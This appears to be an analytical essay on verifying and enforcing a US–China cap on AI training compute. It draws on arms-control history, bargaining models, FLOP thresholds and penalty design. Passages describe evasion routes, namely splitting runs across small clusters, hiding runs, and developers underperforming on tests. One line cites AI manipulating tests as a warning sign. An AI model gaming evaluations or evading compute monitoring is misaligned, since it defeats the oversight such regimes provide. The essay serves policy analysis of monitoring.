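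Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections in December 1962, believing that the American negotiator had mentioned a number between two and four. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. By February the Americans had come down to seven, and they went no lower. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Kennedy and the British prime minister wrote in a joint letter that Khrushchev wanted to start with the number, while they wanted to start with how inspections would work (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

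In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the disagreement over the number of inspections. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections that could take place anywhere in the country.

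In July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he assured Khrushchev the United States had no plans to spy. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman proposed keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. The treaty their governments signed that summer banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where a ban needed no inspectors, but not underground.

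Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors might find new targets and so make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. But Wiesner was not sure that Khrushchev wanted a ban at all, so fear of spying may not have been Khrushchev's only reason for refusing.

### Why proof of compliance is risky

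Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this conflict between assurance and exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, state B can try to arm and state A wants to prevent it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices it with probability τ. A deal saves the two states the cost of a conflict, S, and A can use that saving to reward B for complying. Let G be how much better off B would be newly armed than punished. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, B complies as long as

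$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The bracketed term is the chance that A finds out, either because B succeeds and reveals its new strength or because A notices B's failed attempt.

Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100. A conflict now would leave A with 60 and B with 20 and destroy the other 20. Once armed, B could get 80. Then S is 20 and G is 60. If k is 1, A has to notice at least 17 percent of failed attempts when λ is 0.1 and 44 percent when λ is 0.2.

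Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They add a security requirement that inspections must not reveal so much that A would rather use the information in a conflict than keep the deal. In the example, with payoffs discounted by 1 percent a period, A's conflict payoff is 60 without inspections. A keeps the deal only if inspections raise that payoff to no more than 75 when λ is 0.1, or 69 when λ is 0.2. So the faster B can arm, the more A needs to see and the less B can safely show. A cap would therefore become harder to sustain if breakouts got faster every year.

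If inspections exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let the inspectors see everything. This result is too optimistic for AI because it assumes that enough access makes detection certain and that A can respond as quickly under a deal as without one. Inspectors may never find a hidden cluster, and a government that has sent its researchers home will respond more slowly.

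The historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, since spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through the years it took to build. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit them, partly because it did not want others to find out that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Data centers are more like the aircraft factories than the battleships, because although anyone can see the building, the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work.

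After the Gulf War, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. To be sure the programs had ended, inspectors had to question that office's staff and enter Saddam's palaces, but the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed such visits even though it had suspended its programs by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war if inspectors could have verified disarmament without putting Saddam at risk. That is hard to know, since the United States also wanted Saddam gone and he planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

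### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain number of operations and let the other side monitor it. Companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

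Under this agreement, each country may train models as large as it likes, provided that it notifies the other first. Both governments concede less than they would under a cap, since neither gives up any capability. Daley calls it a weaker bargain but a useful one. He says it would fail if the leading country expected a short lead to become permanent, because that country would have no reason to notify its rival. The agreement also would not stop the race, because each country would learn from the other's declarations how large a training run it had to match.

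One of three warnings Daley takes from arms control is that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. To check that a training run stayed under the threshold, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts show how fast a country could gather computing power in an emergency, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organizes its training.

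He also warns that better monitoring can make spying more effective. An AI system that can find a forbidden run in routine records can use the same records to work out how often a company runs experiments. Governments would have to consider what future AI might extract from data that inspectors stored years earlier.

Governments must also decide how much doubt to accept, which no instrument can settle for them. In 1963, scientists knew that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would produce weaker tremors. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed to the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. The seismology did not determine whether there should be three inspections or seven. Negotiators over compute would have to agree how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Anyone who wanted to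 block the agreement could cite any imaginable evasion as proof that it was worthless.

Daley's central claim is that fear of spying and uncertainty about compliance make each other worse. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the deal in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

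He doesn't measure how strong this loop would be, and governments have escaped it before. When the superpowers began negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. At a plant that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military resisted inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Both governments accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed, and Coe and Vaynman credit the deal to that change of mind as well as to the sensor.

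### Chips that attest to their use

Engineers would like to do for chips what the sensor did for missiles. Secure processors would issue a signed statement about a chip's work, for example that it had done only inference that month. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model or the customers' data. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it sensed tampering. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

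Both governments would have to trust the processor, whoever designed and made it. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the security features of the chips then on sale would withstand a determined state. A long series of accurate statements may also reveal when a company runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. Daley therefore wants "filterability", his term for the inspected country's ability to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but says nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

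### Publishing the research

Plan A takes the opposite approach and leaves few research secrets for an inspector to steal. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, would move all training and experiments to special campuses where American and Chinese auditors watch the machines. Model weights and some training data would stay sealed, even from the companies' own researchers. Anyone in the world could ask for almost everything else, including code and experimental results.

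Outgoing data would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything sent would be public. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take almost twelve days even if nothing else used the channel. A country that wanted to hide a forbidden run in its logs would have to fool everyone who might study the published logs, not just a few overworked auditors.

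A member of METR's staff writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, to examine AI companies this year, METR had to choose its questions in advance and justify each one. This left little room to discover problems it had not thought of. If everything were published, outsiders could look for problems without those limits.

The plan's supplement acknowledges that covert projects could also use published research. It very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. Keeping researchers and machines inside a security boundary and redacting the reports that leave it would reduce this only to 47 percent, because researchers would still take ideas home. Forbidding them to leave or communicate with the outside might reduce it to 14 percent. The plan favors publication on the view that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. If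 a secret breakout is the greater danger, the additional 20 percentage points of leakage under publication matter more, since faster diffusion shortens the response time in Gan's model.

The METR writer likes the idea but thinks it would be very hard to achieve. It would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. China would have to open up as well, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive government. Putting research on separate campuses may help a little, because inspectors would look most closely at the campuses rather than at the data centers that run finished models, where armed forces would presumably do much of their work. Wiesner similarly hoped to put extra inspections where there were few secrets.

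### False alarms

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the monitoring state never mistakes compliance for cheating. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their result much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state could comply and still be punished.

Even accurate monitoring can produce mostly false alarms when it covers many sites and few of them are cheating. Suppose inspectors monitor 2,000 data centers, of which four are cheating. Each check catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites. Inspectors then recheck the flagged sites using a different method, whose errors are independent of the first.

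| Checks failed | Cheating sites | Compliant sites | Chance that a site is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 1,996 | 0.2% |
| One | 3.8 | 99.8 | 3.7% |
| Two | 3.6 | 5.0 | 42% |
| Three | 3.4 | 0.2 | 93% |

After one check, about 26 of every 27 alarms are false. The situation is more dangerous after a second check, when the chance that a flagged site is cheating is 42 percent. If a single cheating site could give the rival a decisive lead, that is well above the 20 percent threshold for acting first in the earlier example. A government would then act even though the site was more likely to be innocent than not. A third check would nearly settle the question, but each check also gives the inspectors another look inside the site.

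The location of an alarm also matters. Kennedy told Khrushchev that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious, and he wanted the right to inspect there for that reason. Similarly, an unexplained surge in electricity use is more suspicious at an unregistered warehouse than at a busy commercial data center.

Puzzling buildings and power surges appear with or without a cap, but in an unmonitored race nobody has the right to inspect them. A government in a race can respond to a suspicious site by building more itself, while a government under a cap has to decide whether to accuse its rival of breaking a treaty. Suspicion should be less dangerous under a cap if inspectors can quickly check again. It could easily be more dangerous if the first alarm automatically triggers penalties, since nearly all of those penalties would fall on sites that had complied.

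Suspicion could be harder to dispel if the suspected country has something else to hide. A data center that runs military software might fail a check for innocent reasons and still be closed to foreign inspectors, making its government look as guilty as Iraq's did. The government would need another way to clear itself, such as showing from outside the building that the site's network connections are too slow for a large training run.

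## Fixed thresholds and graduated limits

Inspectors can report how many operations a data center ran, but they can't judge whether it complied until governments agree on a limit. That limit could be a fixed threshold, a single number that separates permitted from forbidden activity. It could also be graduated, with tiers or an adjustable ceiling, so that duties and penalties increase in steps. MIRI's draft puts tiers of monitoring below a fixed ban, while Plan A relies on an adjustable ceiling.

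### Why a conspicuous line helps

If a couple lose each other in a department store, each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. A sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth solves the problem, even if neither likes the spot. Schelling calls such a solution a focal point.

He thinks negotiators have a similar problem even though they can talk. Within some range, each would rather give way than go without a deal, and each knows this about the other, so either could hold out for slightly better terms than almost any proposal offers. Talks end where neither expects the other to retreat further, usually at a conspicuous point. A negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can stop there, but one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river for the same reason. Even if the case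 for stopping at such a point is weak, a negotiator can at least argue that there is no more obvious place to stop.

Schelling concludes that unspoken agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. One of his examples is poison gas, which the European powers kept off the battlefield in the Second World War without much of a formal agreement. "No gas" was a simpler rule than "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the line between atomic and other weapons held, though he doubts that the two sides could have settled on a maximum size of atomic bomb. Rivals may respect a rule against any use of a weapon partly because they might not find another rule in time if they broke it.

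A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't stand out from other possible limits, since 10²³ and 10²⁵ are equally round numbers. A ban on training any new model would be closer to a total ban on poison gas, which leaves no amount to negotiate, but governments would have to give up far more. They can still make one number stand out by writing it into a treaty. Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits because they prevent disputes over wording. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The two governments generally observed that limit for sixteen years before they ratified the treaty.

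### Advancing up to the line

A clear line also lets a rival see how far it can go. States that use threats to stop a nuclear program often announce a red line, such as enriching uranium, testing a bomb or building one. The political scientists Altman and Miller study the weaknesses in each choice of red line that let a government advance its program while limiting the punishment. Singh's *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012) cited an estimate that Iran was two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, a position it had reached by proceeding carefully. Singh still wanted Washington to define its red lines, because he thought they would help diplomacy and prevent a war.

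Under a compute cap, companies would have a commercial reason to train up to the limit, so many legal runs would probably end just below it. If inspectors' measurements can be off by 10 percent, they could mistake a run at 95 percent of the limit for a violation.

Governments also have to decide what a limit should prohibit. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's line against an Iranian nuclear weapon with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's line against an Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's line treats having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as practically the same as having a bomb. A FLOP limit similarly uses the quantity of an ingredient to stand for the finished product. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticizes policymakers for preferring things they can count. He argues that during the Cold War they debated force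 balances and treaty loopholes without paying enough attention to Soviet goals, which determined whether those balances and loopholes mattered.

When a rival crosses the line, the other government must either carry out its threat or back down in public. It can avoid that choice by keeping the threat vague. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes the American envoy Robert Malley's 2021 warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear program got "too close for comfort". That wording kept Washington's options open, but Tehran had to guess how far it could go before the United States acted.

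Stronger states drew the lines for Iran, whereas under a compute cap the United States and China would each be bound by the line they enforced. Each would therefore have some reason to avoid severe penalties for small errors, since it might make such errors itself.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets three thresholds, which produce these rules:

| Training run | Rule |
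|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Developer reports its code, data and planned FLOP beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the training compute of the best open models of August 2025. They did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, so hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

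The limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can stop people from using those copies, but inspectors could stop anyone from improving them with a lot of further training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task, would still be possible. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it would stay within the limit for any model trained with up to 10²⁵ FLOP.

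According to the notes, the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training is meant for models made before the agreement, but the draft's definition of post-training also covers later stages in training a new model. The articles on definitions and training don't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would add up to nine times the limit, although inspectors could refuse to approve them. Chips can do more operations per second at lower numerical precision. To keep developers from exploiting this, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

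### How the line drifts from the danger

As algorithms and data improve, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. The most recent estimates of how fast this happens come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which pools four measurements. In one, the price of running an open model that reaches a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.22 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. In another, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, but those data end in 2023.

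Other estimates range much more widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of only 1.6 when model size and the amount of data are held constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho includes better data and later stages of training. His best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but he calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change daily. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16 to 60 for matching a capability someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one.

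These differences matter a great deal for a fixed limit:

| Yearly efficiency gain | What a legal 10²⁴ run does after three years, in today's FLOP | Limit needed by then to keep its original effect | Years until a legal run equals 10²⁷ of today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 14.7 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 3.0 |

The last column uses the danger level from the earlier breakout example. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a company could reach that level after three years without breaking any rule. To prevent this by lowering the limit, the parties would have to ban runs one-tenth the size of the largest that the draft allows without reporting. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous training would also become possible on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer chip were ever enough,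 limits on compute would probably be useless.

A cap might slow the drift, though. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some inventions help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

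Better data would still improve models at a fixed scale. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of the training compute. Under MIRI's draft, strong older models would stay in use, so new models below the limit could learn from them unless inspectors forbade distillation.

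Scher and colleagues, who would ban research that makes AI training more efficient, worry most about sudden gains, because steady ones would at least give warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If an invention of that size leaked, the limit would immediately be about seven times too loose.

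Training limits also leave out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing rule based on training compute imposes any duty on it. In the paper's illustration, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each problem or reasons for longer. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up AI research much. METR's October assessment credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests this is no longer true. Scher and colleagues say limits on inference would need more intrusive monitoring, and it is unclear how well that monitoring would work.

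Developers can also divide one training run among many sites. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. This would be illegal under the draft, which counts chips as a single cluster if they work on the same task or have fast connections. But it would be hard to detect, because no single site would be large enough to require monitoring.

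### Limits that move

A limit can keep pace with the danger only if someone can change it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. The panel would need a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The paper cites the European Union as an example of how to make changes quickly, since the Commission can update the FLOP thresholds in the AI Act without full parliamentary approval. However, developers would have a reason to do badly on the tests if they knew that a good result would lower everyone's limit.

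MIRI's draft has a similar procedure. The agreement's technical body would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what each amount of compute can achieve. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could immediately lower the thresholds, but only for thirty days. Keeping them lower after that would require the consent of the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. A government whose companies had just found a more efficient method could therefore restore the old limit by withholding its consent. The parties could reverse the default, so that a lower limit stayed in force until both voted to raise it. Each might then fear that the other would use technical findings to hold it back.

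Plan A's ceiling would mostly go up. Its main advantage is that neither government would have to give up progress altogether, so both would have less reason to leave. Its disadvantage is that they would have to renegotiate repeatedly, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, and each change would make the existing limit harder to defend. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that the United States, Israel and others gravely damaged their credibility by constantly shifting the lines they drew for Iran. A limit that moves on a published schedule, or by a formula agreed in advance, should have less of this problem, since a change would not be a concession to anyone.

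Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or halt in certain steps of development, instead of setting a permanent speed limit. Examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in chip use. These signs are more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations is. But "rapid" and "unusual" have no agreed meaning, and each government could insist that only its rival's companies had shown the signs. Even Anthropic and METR disagreed over Anthropic's early warning threshold.

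### Penalties that rise in steps

Governments can also respond to a violation in steps. MIRI's draft would require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and then call for sanctions. The last step would be "protective actions," which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A state that took them would have to state publicly the conditions under which it would stop.

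The usual objection is that small violations accumulate. A state could exceed the limit by 20 percent, accept a mild penalty and later do it again. If each unpunished excess became the new norm, four of them would double the limit and thirteen would raise it more than tenfold. The first penalty therefore can't be too mild. If inspectors caught three out of ten training runs that exceeded the limit and deleted the resulting models, the penalty would have to be at least 2.3 times a model's value to keep states from gaining, on average, by cheating.

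### A run at 1.2 times the limit

Suppose a company in country B secretly trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and country A finds out. The extra compute itself matters very little, because if efficiency triples every year, any company will be able to train an equally good model legally two months later. But A doesn't know whether the company made a mistake, whether B is testing A, or whether the run is part of a much larger project. The run may also be over already, since 10,000 H100s could finish it in about 33 hours, which is less time than B would have to acknowledge a complaint under MIRI's rules.

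In the fixed design, A has announced that it will leave the agreement if anyone exceeds the limit. In the graduated design, B must first hand over the records, delete the model, and give up the use of some chips for three months. B faces harsher penalties if it refuses or offends again.

| | Fixed threshold, one response | Graduated limit |
|---|---|---|
| A's choices | Give up the agreement over a 20 percent excess, or let it pass | Demand the records and apply the first penalty, then go further if B refuses |
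| B's choices | Deny the run, or admit it and lose the agreement | Admit it at a modest price, or refuse and face the next penalty |
| If it was a mistake | A small error may end the cap | The cap probably survives |
| If B was testing A | B may learn that A's threat was a bluff | B learns what a small violation costs |
| If B is breaking out | A can respond at once | B may gain days or weeks |

The fixed design gives B a strong reason to deny everything. It also gives B no reason to stop at 1.2 times the limit, since a run a thousand times the limit would bring the same response. The graduated design lets B resolve the dispute with little harm to itself, which also makes a refusal stronger evidence that B is hiding something else. A government with nothing else to hide would probably rather hand over the records of one run than face sanctions, although military secrets could still make an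 innocent government refuse.

A government that was actually breaking out might accept the first penalties to gain time. In the earlier example, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips needed 290 days to reach the danger level, so A could spend a week or two asking questions. A violator with a million chips needed only 29 days, and two weeks would use up nearly half of that. Graduated penalties therefore suit a cap that leaves A a long time to respond, and as that time shrinks, A would have to skip steps.

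MIRI's draft includes graduated penalties, but B could block many of them if B were the United States or China. The Executive Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. B could therefore veto a finding against itself, as well as a surprise inspection of the suspected site. A could still impose its own sanctions. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, and justifies protective actions on that basis. A run at 1.2 times the limit could thus start a dispute in which the two governments had few agreed steps between asking for an explanation and sabotage.

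The parties could reduce this danger by excluding the accused government from the vote. They could also treat secrecy as a more serious breach than size. Declared and undeclared runs differ in kind, which Schelling thought rivals could recognize and defend, whereas 1.2 differs from 1 only in degree. A would then respond firmly to any undeclared run and mildly to a declared one that went somewhat over the limit. The parties would still need a threshold for which runs must be declared, but it could be as low as MIRI's 10²², where a company that stayed just below it would avoid little more than paperwork.

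## Caps that freeze one country's lead

A limit that applies equally to every company can still favor one country. If all developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, American companies would have better models than Chinese companies and many more chips to run them on. A cap can last only if both governments accept that lead or the leading country gives up some of it.

### Who would be frozen where

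The United States has about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms have access to, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The gap in production is far wider. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which together would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Chinese firms make up some of the difference by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, so Washington partly controls how far behind they are.

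Rhodium Group projects the American lead under two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. Under a strict one, it would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw permission to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
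|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Washington moved toward the strict policy in November, with a rule that restricts Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centers.

Chinese models are months behind American ones. A cap on training would preserve that gap, while a cap on chips would freeze China at a sixth of the American total. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry, health care and government, and are not aiming for human-level general AI. If so, Beijing may care more about having enough chips to run ordinary models than about having the best one.

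### What each side would accept

Negotiators have four basic options. They can freeze both countries' compute at current levels, let China catch up, set the same ceiling for both, or keep the United States ahead and compensate China with access to AI or a share of the revenue.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any of these would suit both governments. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but they are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Inspections that show whether a country is complying don't make the terms more attractive to its government. Friedman notes that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

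Whether acceptable terms exist depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose each government cares only about its share of control over a future without catastrophe. If both race, the United States expects a share a and China expects a share b. A race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and a deal does so with probability c. Each government then wants at least (1 − r)/(1 − c) of what it expects from racing, and some division satisfies both if

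$$\frac{1-r}{1-c}\,(a+b) \le 1$$

In Gan's game, the risk is 40 percent in a race and 10 percent under mutual restraint, so each country needs at least two thirds of the control it expects from a race. If the United States expects 80 percent and China 20 percent, they need at least 53 and 13 percent. That leaves a third to bargain over, though an equal split would give the United States slightly too little. If a race carried a risk of only 15 percent, they would need 76 and 19 percent, which leaves about 6 percent. Overconfidence could eliminate that margin. At that lower risk, if China expected 40 percent instead of 20, no division would satisfy both.

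By the same arithmetic, a freeze could look generous or insulting to China, depending on how it expects the American lead to change. Suppose, very crudely, that each country's share of control would match its share of their combined compute. A freeze at six to one gives China 14 percent of control. If China expects the American lead to shrink to three to one by 2030, it needs 17 percent to accept, so it refuses. If it expects seventeen to one, it needs only 4 percent and should be glad to sign. The freeze becomes worth signing once China expects a lead above about 3.7 to one, a figure well inside Rhodium Group's range.

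### The threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling, which means restricting trade to slow China's AI, so that Beijing has a reason to accept mutual limits.

The threat would work by making the alternative to a deal worse. In the example above, it could raise the lead China expects to face without a deal from 3-to-1 to 17-to-1, and so persuade China to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. By that logic, a severe enough threat could even win a permanent freeze, but Salib assumes it could not. Governments care about rank as well as security, as Japan's resentment of its naval ratio between the world wars showed. A threat may get China to negotiate, but the terms probably still have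 to offer it some way out of second place.

Washington has leverage over China beyond chips. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, points out that China's new lithography machines are not ready for production, and that servicing by American and allied firms helps China develop them faster. Existing export rules would let Washington respond.

But the threat helps only if signing the deal would avert it. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States can safely slow down only if China is slowed in parallel, so they want the strictest controls. If those controls stayed in place under a deal, China would face them whether or not it signed. The November rule could become a bargaining chip only if Washington were willing to relax it.

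The leverage may not last, either. China is trying to do without American chips, and the more it succeeds, the more easily it could leave a deal it signed under pressure.

### Who gains from a tie

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need less persuading. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project reasons that China shares American fears about AI and is also losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

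One critic of Plan A replies that China may not think it is losing. The critic says that American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but that China leads in batteries, electric cars, rare earths, industrial robots, power plants and much else. On this view, a confident, rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history because of a gap of a few months. The AI Futures Project conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realize that such a gap could be fatal. It added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the party falling behind generally does.

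American critics object to caps because China would benefit. ITIF's *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026) proposes judging economic agreements by whether they strengthen or weaken China's most important industries, especially relative to America's. By that test, Washington should reject a deal that made both countries safer if it also narrowed the industrial gap between them.

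In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that limits would bind the United States more than China. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

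The claim about courts has some force, because a country with independent courts and a free press would find a violation harder to hide. Equal inspection rights would therefore not give the two sides equal assurance. But slowing the leader closes the gap only if China keeps advancing, so this part of the argument requires either that China cheats successfully or that the terms let it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg think successful cheating is likely because they consider meaningful verification of AI impossible. Their historical example supports this less well, since they say that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and lacked the will to respond.

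They would rather have the United States deny China chips, tools, software and talent on its own. They cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. But they also describe how badly existing controls leak, through resellers in Singapore and through cloud services that Chinese customers can rent. If Washington can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will also have trouble enforcing a blockade, under which it would have no inspectors in China.

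### Paying for second place

Compensation might persuade China to accept less than parity. The obvious thing to offer is chips, and the United States has already begun to sell some. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case exports of the H200, and in May the Commerce Department approved sales to ten leading Chinese technology firms, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that millions of chips could upend the race, while a small, gradual supply could give Washington leverage without much reducing its lead.

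Chips are an awkward concession to offer China, because they are also what it needs to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The gradual supply of chips that Carnegie describes would also be easy to stop. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners have learned from repeated reversals that Washington can revoke and restore access for political reasons. By the time of the January rule, Beijing had already committed the capital to make that rule's concession irrelevant.

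Access to finished models might work better. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with built-in guarantees could let a country run a rival's model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The arrangement could also prevent the owner from withdrawing the model later, while still letting it charge a market price. China would keep its access after a change of US president, and the United States would not have to share how to build the next model. But Friedman thinks Beijing could prefer weaker AI that it fully controls to relying on American systems.

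### Guarantees about the balance of power

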